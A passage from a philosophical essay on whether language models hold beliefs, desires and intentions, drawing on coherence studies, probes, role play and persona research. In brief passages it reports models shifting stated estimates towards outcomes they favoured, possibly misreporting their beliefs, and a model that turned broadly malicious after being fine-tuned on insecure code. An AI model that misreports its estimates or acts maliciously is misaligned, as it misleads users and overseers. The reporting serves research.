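Smolin and Wilder used three kinds of case. In one, the model read a short profile of a real patient and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result. There were 500 cases of each kind, and nine models responded to sixteen prompts about each case.

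Three of the prompts asked how likely something was, such as the patient having the disease. The model had to give a number, pick one of five ranges, or choose from a scale running from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Most of these came in three forms that should lead a consistent decision maker to the same choice. For example, one prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. A second described missing a case as four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. A third offered a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. In each case, the right answer is yes if the probability is at least 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

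The researchers then assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all sixteen answers about a case. They interpreted z as the model's degree of belief, for instance that the patient has the disease. For a yes-or-no decision, the probability p that the model says yes depends on z as follows:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + β ln(z/(1 − z))

where each prompt has its own α and its own positive β. Suppose α is 2.77 and β is 2. The model then says yes half the time when z is 0.2, about 80% of the time when z is one third, and about 20% of the time when z is one ninth. If α and β were both ten times as large, it would say yes almost always above 0.2 and almost never below it.

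The test would show little if the formula were not this simple. If Smolin and Wilder had allowed any function of z, the digits of a single number could have encoded all sixteen answers, and z would have fitted even a model that answered at random. Flexible mappings between activations and algorithms have the same problem.

They estimated α and β for each prompt from some of the cases. For each new case, they worked out z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For yes-or-no decisions, concordance is the same as AUROC, which Poulis and colleagues used for truth probes. The most capable models they tested scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more complicated curves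 did not improve the predictions.

Smolin and Wilder also tested the formula on forms of prompt, such as the bets, and kinds of case that they had left out when fitting it. The predictions remained very accurate for the best models but became much worse for the others. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction, an inconsistency that largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the best models, the probability they stated when asked had more than 90% of the predictive power of a z calculated from all the other answers.

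### Explaining the coherence

On Dennett's view, these results come close to showing that the best models have degrees of belief, at least about questions like these. Smolin and Wilder don't draw that conclusion. They wanted to know whether talk of belief helps predict what a model will do, and they point out that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. They also leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state. They tested only single decisions, so their results don't show whether a model would keep the same estimate throughout a longer task.

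A realist can still learn something from the results, because coherent answers need an explanation. Perhaps whenever the model reads about the patient, it enters a state that represents how likely the disease is, and all its decisions depend on that state. But z is a number that the researchers inferred from the answers, and nobody has found it inside a model. The sixteen answers also came from separate runs, so no single set of activations produced them all, and at most the same kind of state occurred in each run.

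The answers could agree for other reasons. Every prompt about a patient contained the same profile, and a model might have a separate routine for each kind of question, all of which gave weight to age, diabetes and blood pressure. Its answers would then agree because the routines used the same facts, even if no state in the model represented the patient's risk. z would fit Block's table machine perfectly if its programmers made one estimate for each patient and filled in all sixteen answers to match, but z would then be the programmers' degree of belief.

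But a shared estimate explains the best models' results more simply than separate routines do. If bets and instructions went through different routines, it would be a coincidence that the same α and β, adjusted only for the threshold in the prompt, worked for both. The estimate might be partly in the text, since the prompts asked models to give their reasoning first. A model could write that the risk is about 15% and then compare this figure with the threshold. Experimenters could test that by changing the figure.

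Smolin and Wilder suggest that researchers can use behavioural results to work out what to look for inside a model. For example, an experimenter could train a probe to predict z from the activations, then increase the state that the probe detects. If the model's stated probability, its bets and its screening decisions all shifted by about as much as the fitted curves predict, that would be strong evidence that one state underlay all three. If only the stated probability changed, z would probably be a summary of several processes.

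### How much internal evidence can settle

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world by the standards of the main theories of representation. They leave open whether models also have stable dispositions to act, which nearly every theory of belief and desire requires. Coding agents are some of the best evidence that models do, since these agents divide a large job into parts, write a plan, run tests and try again when something fails. But the user sets the agent's goal, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last one.

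Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat is instability, because a small change to a prompt can make a model behave very differently. One reply is that every session creates a different agent. On this view, the agent that plays chess in one session wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another agent wrote in an earlier session. Another is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces all the varied behaviour, and that models don't always say what they believe.

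An interpretationist can use only behaviour to choose between these replies, whereas a realist can also look for the goal inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore expect realists to find the choice easier. They note that we have much less behavioural evidence about models than about people, but "perfect internal access" to models. However, this access is to the numbers inside a model, and the disputes over truth probes show how hard it can be to work out what those numbers represent.

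Friedman and Duede doubt that looking inside a model will be enough, citing an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense objects in the dark with electric fields, and researchers used to study them by applying signals to the whole fish. They had to watch the fish hunt to realise that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

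Claude's planned rhymes raise a similar problem. The philosopher Williams asked whether the state that represents the last word of a line is an intention. One reason for doubt was that a model that has settled on "hat" often writes a line that would also suit "cat", which doesn't look like commitment. Friedman and Duede reply that sensible people also leave a good alternative open as they carry out their plans. Researchers can't easily tell a weak commitment from a prudent one by examining a single state during a single task.

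### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. Suppose Ann thinks the shop closes at five. She may plan as if it closed at half past four if she needs medicine for a sick child, but she probably won't if she only wants bread. Her belief about the closing time is the same in both cases, but what she takes for granted depends on how much a mistake would matter.

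So beliefs should respond to evidence and stay much the same when only the stakes change, but on any one occasion a belief and an acceptance can look alike. While Ann plans her trip for the medicine, a state with the content that the shop closes at half past four guides her actions and fits the rest of her plan. Similarly, a state in a model could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements for belief and still be an acceptance. A probe trained on plainly true and false statements does little to distinguish the two, because a model that believes such a statement usually has no reason not to accept it too.

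Models' estimates sometimes depend on the stakes. In the bet about giraffes, several models moved their estimates towards whichever number would send money to a good cause. This suggests that the estimates did not simply express beliefs, though the models may have had a belief about the number of spots and misreported it. But changes between contexts do not always indicate acceptance. Friedman and Duede note that some philosophers think people have different beliefs in different contexts, as David Lewis seems to have had about Nassau Street.

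The philosopher Grace Helton argued that a state is a belief only if strong contrary evidence can change it. This seems to count against attributing beliefs to language models, since their weights stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model's activations do change when it reads new evidence in a conversation. By Helton's standard, models could therefore have occurrent beliefs even if the information in their weights did not count as standing belief.

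### Changing the costs and the evidence

The kidney study varied the stakes, but it can't show whether the models' estimates were beliefs or acceptances. Suppose a model treated every patient as more likely to be ill whenever a prompt described missing a case as harmful. In the fitted formula, this would look like a lower threshold for screening, because raising ln(z/(1 − z)) by a fixed amount s has the same effect as adding βs to α.

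Internal evidence could separate the two. An experimenter would first find a state that carries the model's estimate when the prompt doesn't mention costs, and would confirm by intervention that the model's decisions depend on it. She would then read that state while varying the costs and the evidence separately. With made-up numbers, the readings for one patient might be:

| Prompt | If the state is a belief | If it is an acceptance |
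|---|---|---|
| No mention of costs | 15% | 15% |
| Missing the disease is very costly | 15% | 40% |
| A false alarm is very costly | 15% | 5% |
| No mention of costs, but a blood test suggests disease | 60% | 60% |

Raising the stakes of each kind of mistake in turn is important because high stakes might make a model think harder, which could also change a belief. But more careful thought about the same patient should not raise the estimate when one mistake is serious and lower it when the other is. The decision whether to screen would probably change with the stakes in both columns, so the decisions alone would not distinguish the two.

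The experimenter should then give the model a different task in the same conversation, such as forecasting how many of the clinic's patients will turn out to have the disease. The costs of screening don't matter to the forecast, so a belief should carry over to it, while an acceptance should lapse. She would also need to rule out that the probe was only reacting to mentions of costs. She could do this by including patients with a confirmed diagnosis, for whom the probe's readings should hardly change however the prompt describes the costs.

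Friedman and Duede would vary much more than this, including the model's instructions, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They think internal methods have a place, but studies of behaviour should come first and can answer many practical questions without settling whether models have beliefs. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict or control a model, but a realist who wants to know whether an attribution is true still has to connect the behaviour to a state.

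### Keeping a log of attitudes

Chalmers has a more ambitious long-term goal, thought logging, in which one system would keep a running list of another system's attitudes. In his example, the log of a chess program records its goal of winning, its judgment with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, its goal of making that move, and then the move itself. An ideal log would also give the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism responsible for it. It could not include every attitude, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only active attitudes or the most important ones.

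The idea comes from a problem philosophers discussed in the 1970s. David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how to work out from those facts what Karl believed, wanted and meant. In Donald Davidson's version, the interpreter could use only behaviour. Chalmers asks the same question about an AI system, given its weights, activations, history and surroundings. Answering it requires a theory of content, because activations are not labelled with the propositions they represent.

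Chalmers finds two principles in most such theories: a state represents what it carries information about, and what it represents depends on how the system uses it. Probes rely mainly on the information principle, and interventions rely mainly on the use principle. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, while the use principle often leaves open which of several contents a state has. Chalmers acknowledges that nobody has a complete theory, but he thinks partial ones should be possible and that work on AI may improve them.

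Current methods can produce parts of such a log. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one Claude model, and amplifying it made the model mention the bridge constantly. That feature represents an object rather than a proposition. In 2024 Feng and colleagues got closer to propositions by using probes to find the names and countries in a text and then determine which of them the model had linked. With these probes, they could recover that Greg lives in Italy, not just that the text mentioned both.

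Recording whether each proposition is a goal, a judgement or a supposition would be harder. To train a probe for goals, researchers would need examples of goals that they already knew a model had. Behaviour can provide a check. Chalmers thinks that a system with beliefs and desires must at least roughly do what it believes will get it what it wants. If the log listed winning as the chess program's goal and recorded its judgement that the queen move would win, but the program then moved a pawn, the log would probably be wrong or incomplete.

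### Starting from what ChatGPT does

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that we can attribute attitudes without first settling on a theory of them. They claim that systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions in the full sense, though they leave consciousness aside. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. They then infer the full set of attitudes through connections we normally take for granted, for example that someone who answers a question knows the answer, and that someone who knows something believes it. They do not think made-up facts and bad plans count against this, since people produce those too.

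They treat desire in a similar way, using a list of typical features, according to Friedman and Duede. Someone who wants something tends to act to bring it about, be pleased when it seems to have happened, believe it is good and notice information about it. A system has the desire if it has enough of these features. On this approach, the finding that models write no better for outcomes they prefer would be evidence against a desire but would not rule it out.

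A realist will object to the first step. Block's machine prints "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. If that counts as answering a question, answering a question does not imply knowing the answer. If it doesn't count, because only something with knowledge can answer a question, we can't tell by watching ChatGPT that it answers questions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions, which is another reason not to treat those judgements as plain observations. We normally assume that a stranger who gives the right answer knows it, but we already know a lot about how people come to give right answers.

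Cappelen and Dever also argue that internal evidence is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding mental states. They imagine a brain with a "Chomsky module" that constrains what the brain does but is not directly part of its neural circuits. Someone who studied only neurons firing would never discover the module, even though nobody could explain how the brain works without referring to it. The example is a good reason not to infer that a state is absent just because one method failed to find it. But the module affects behaviour, so the example does not show that a system could have beliefs without inner states that cause its behaviour.

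### The object that nobody had in mind

Even if ChatGPT answers questions, it is not obvious what is answering. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a part. Hidden text at the start of the conversation introduces a helpful assistant, and the model continues as such an assistant would. Because it has learnt from novels, screenplays and interviews, it can also play a rejected lover or a rogue AI. They call the model, together with the program that picks its words, a simulator. In their view, a character can at least appear to have beliefs, but the simulator has none, "not even simulated versions".

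They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. Eventually the user gives up and asks what it was, and the chatbot says it was a teapot, which fits all its answers. But if the user has the program generate the last reply again, the chatbot may name a bucket, which fits them equally well. Anyone who thought that it had a particular object in mind would have correctly predicted that its answers would be consistent, but would have been wrong about the object. The answers were consistent because each one took account of the earlier ones in the transcript. (This explanation is not available for the kidney study, where the sixteen answers came from separate runs.)

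Whether a chatbot has chosen an object depends on the system. Shanahan and colleagues note that an agent could record its choice in a hidden monologue, and many models now reason in writing before they reply. Researchers could also look for the object in the model's activations, as they found "spider" in a model that had not written the word. If they replaced "teapot" with "bucket" there mid-game and the later answers changed to fit a bucket, the model must have been using a choice it had already made.

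Shanahan and colleagues apply the same idea to mistakes. Suppose a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup tells a user that France are the champions. A person who said this would probably believe it. Shanahan and colleagues think the model is instead playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018. But playing a part does not prevent someone from having beliefs, since actors have beliefs too. The paper also concerns models that have only been pretrained, and it takes no position on whether a model represents its characters internally.

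Role play shows that a character's beliefs need not belong to the network. Suppose a network writes a story, narrated by a minister, in which the French government has moved to Lyon. The minister believes that Lyon is the capital, but attributing that belief to the network would be over-attribution. This mistake is unlikely when the text is obviously a story. It is easier to make when the character is a helpful assistant who correctly says that Paris is the capital, because the assistant's belief and the network's, if it has one, would have the same content.

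The character might also be a believer in its own right. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that a character emerges within a conversation, sustained by the user and one or more models, and that attributing mental states to it is an efficient way to predict how the conversation will go. That may well be enough for Dennett to count the character as a believer. A realist would also want to know which states carry its beliefs, which would have to be in the models, the transcript or the user.

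### Network, conversation or persona

Smolin and Wilder measured how much different conversations with the same network have in common. For 30 cases of each kind, they had two models reason about the case five times and give a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, so the same network can give different estimates for the same case. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions that followed another, but answers and decisions generally agreed better when they followed the same reasoning.

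Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, not to an abstract model or hardware. The hardware is a poor candidate because one conversation may pass through several computers, each of which handles many conversations at once. Chalmers thinks the same entity can continue even if the company switches the conversation to a different model.

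Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, reject this last claim because of how a transformer uses earlier text. Its attention heads store lists of numbers for each token, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. These stored activations can include a plan, such as the word that will end a rhyme. A different model cannot use them, so it has to compute its own from the transcript and might finish the line with a different word. If the same model resumes on another computer, it may also have to reread the transcript, but it recomputes almost exactly the same activations.

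A model's character can change a great deal within one conversation, so Beckmann and Butlin also consider whether beliefs belong to personas. A persona, in their sense, is a stable set of dispositions that we can recognise across contexts as a character with broadly coherent beliefs and values. They think that some personas depend on persona vectors, which are directions in activation space that affect a model's behaviour in almost every context. In one study, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to half of the unrelated questions they asked, while a copy trained on secure code gave none. In later studies of similar cases, researchers found directions that produced the malicious behaviour when added and suppressed it when subtracted.

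Other researchers had three models answer questions as 275 different characters, from an analyst to a ghost. The models' activations differed mainly in how close each character was to the usual helpful assistant. A long conversation about a model's own experience could gradually move the model from the assistant towards Aura, Chalmers's name for a character that claims to be conscious.

In such a conversation with the model Qwen 3 32B, Beckmann and Butlin left the transcript alone and changed only the stored activations for the model's own words, moving them towards the assistant persona. They asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original activations and a language model every time with the edited ones. Beckmann and Butlin describe the experiment as preliminary, but it suggests that a persona persists through stored activations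 as well as the words of the transcript.

Beckmann and Butlin do not choose between three views of who the believer is when a conversation drifts from the assistant to Aura. The simplest is that each conversation has a single believer. Another is that the conversation contains two believers in succession, and a third is that every appearance of Aura, in any conversation with that network, is the same believer. Against the view that there are two in succession, they mention Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed drastically after an iron rod went through his brain. We still regard him as one person, partly because he kept his memories, and Aura similarly has access to everything the model stored while it was the assistant.

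A realist can ask who holds each belief or desire separately, because some may depend on the persona and others may not. The evidence so far is mixed. The preference direction that Gilg and colleagues found changed with the persona, and so did a direction representing whether a claim is factual, in a study cited by Beckmann and Butlin. They also cite a study by Sturgeon and colleagues in which models played historical figures convincingly while their representations of truth stayed largely the same. Training that made models generally malicious changed those representations more. So if a model plays Charles Darwin defending his mistaken theory of heredity, the mistake is probably only the character's. It is less clear whether the same is true of a false claim from a model whose persona has changed more deeply.

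Beckmann and Butlin's method could help to show whether a belief belongs to the conversation, the network or the persona. Their other questions were about experience, morality and safety, but an experimenter could also ask about facts. Suppose she tells a model that the key is in the chest, lets the conversation drift towards the Aura persona, and then edits the stored activations back towards the assistant. If the model still answers that the key is in the chest, but the same network does not give that answer in a new conversation, the belief belongs to the conversation. If it answers that Paris is the capital of France before and after the edit, and in new conversations too, the network is the best candidate for the believer. If the edit reverses its answer about whether it minds being switched off, that attitude probably belongs to the persona.

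The model's answer could change while its belief stays the same, since a persona may affect only what the model says. So the experimenter would also have to find the states that produce the answers and check whether the edit altered them. In the story about Lyon, she could look for a state that is active while the minister is speaking and has the content that Paris is the capital. She could then interrupt the story to ask for help with a real visit to the French parliament. If the model directed her to Paris, and suppressing that state made it direct her to Lyon instead, she would have good evidence that the network had kept its own belief while it wrote the minister's lines.
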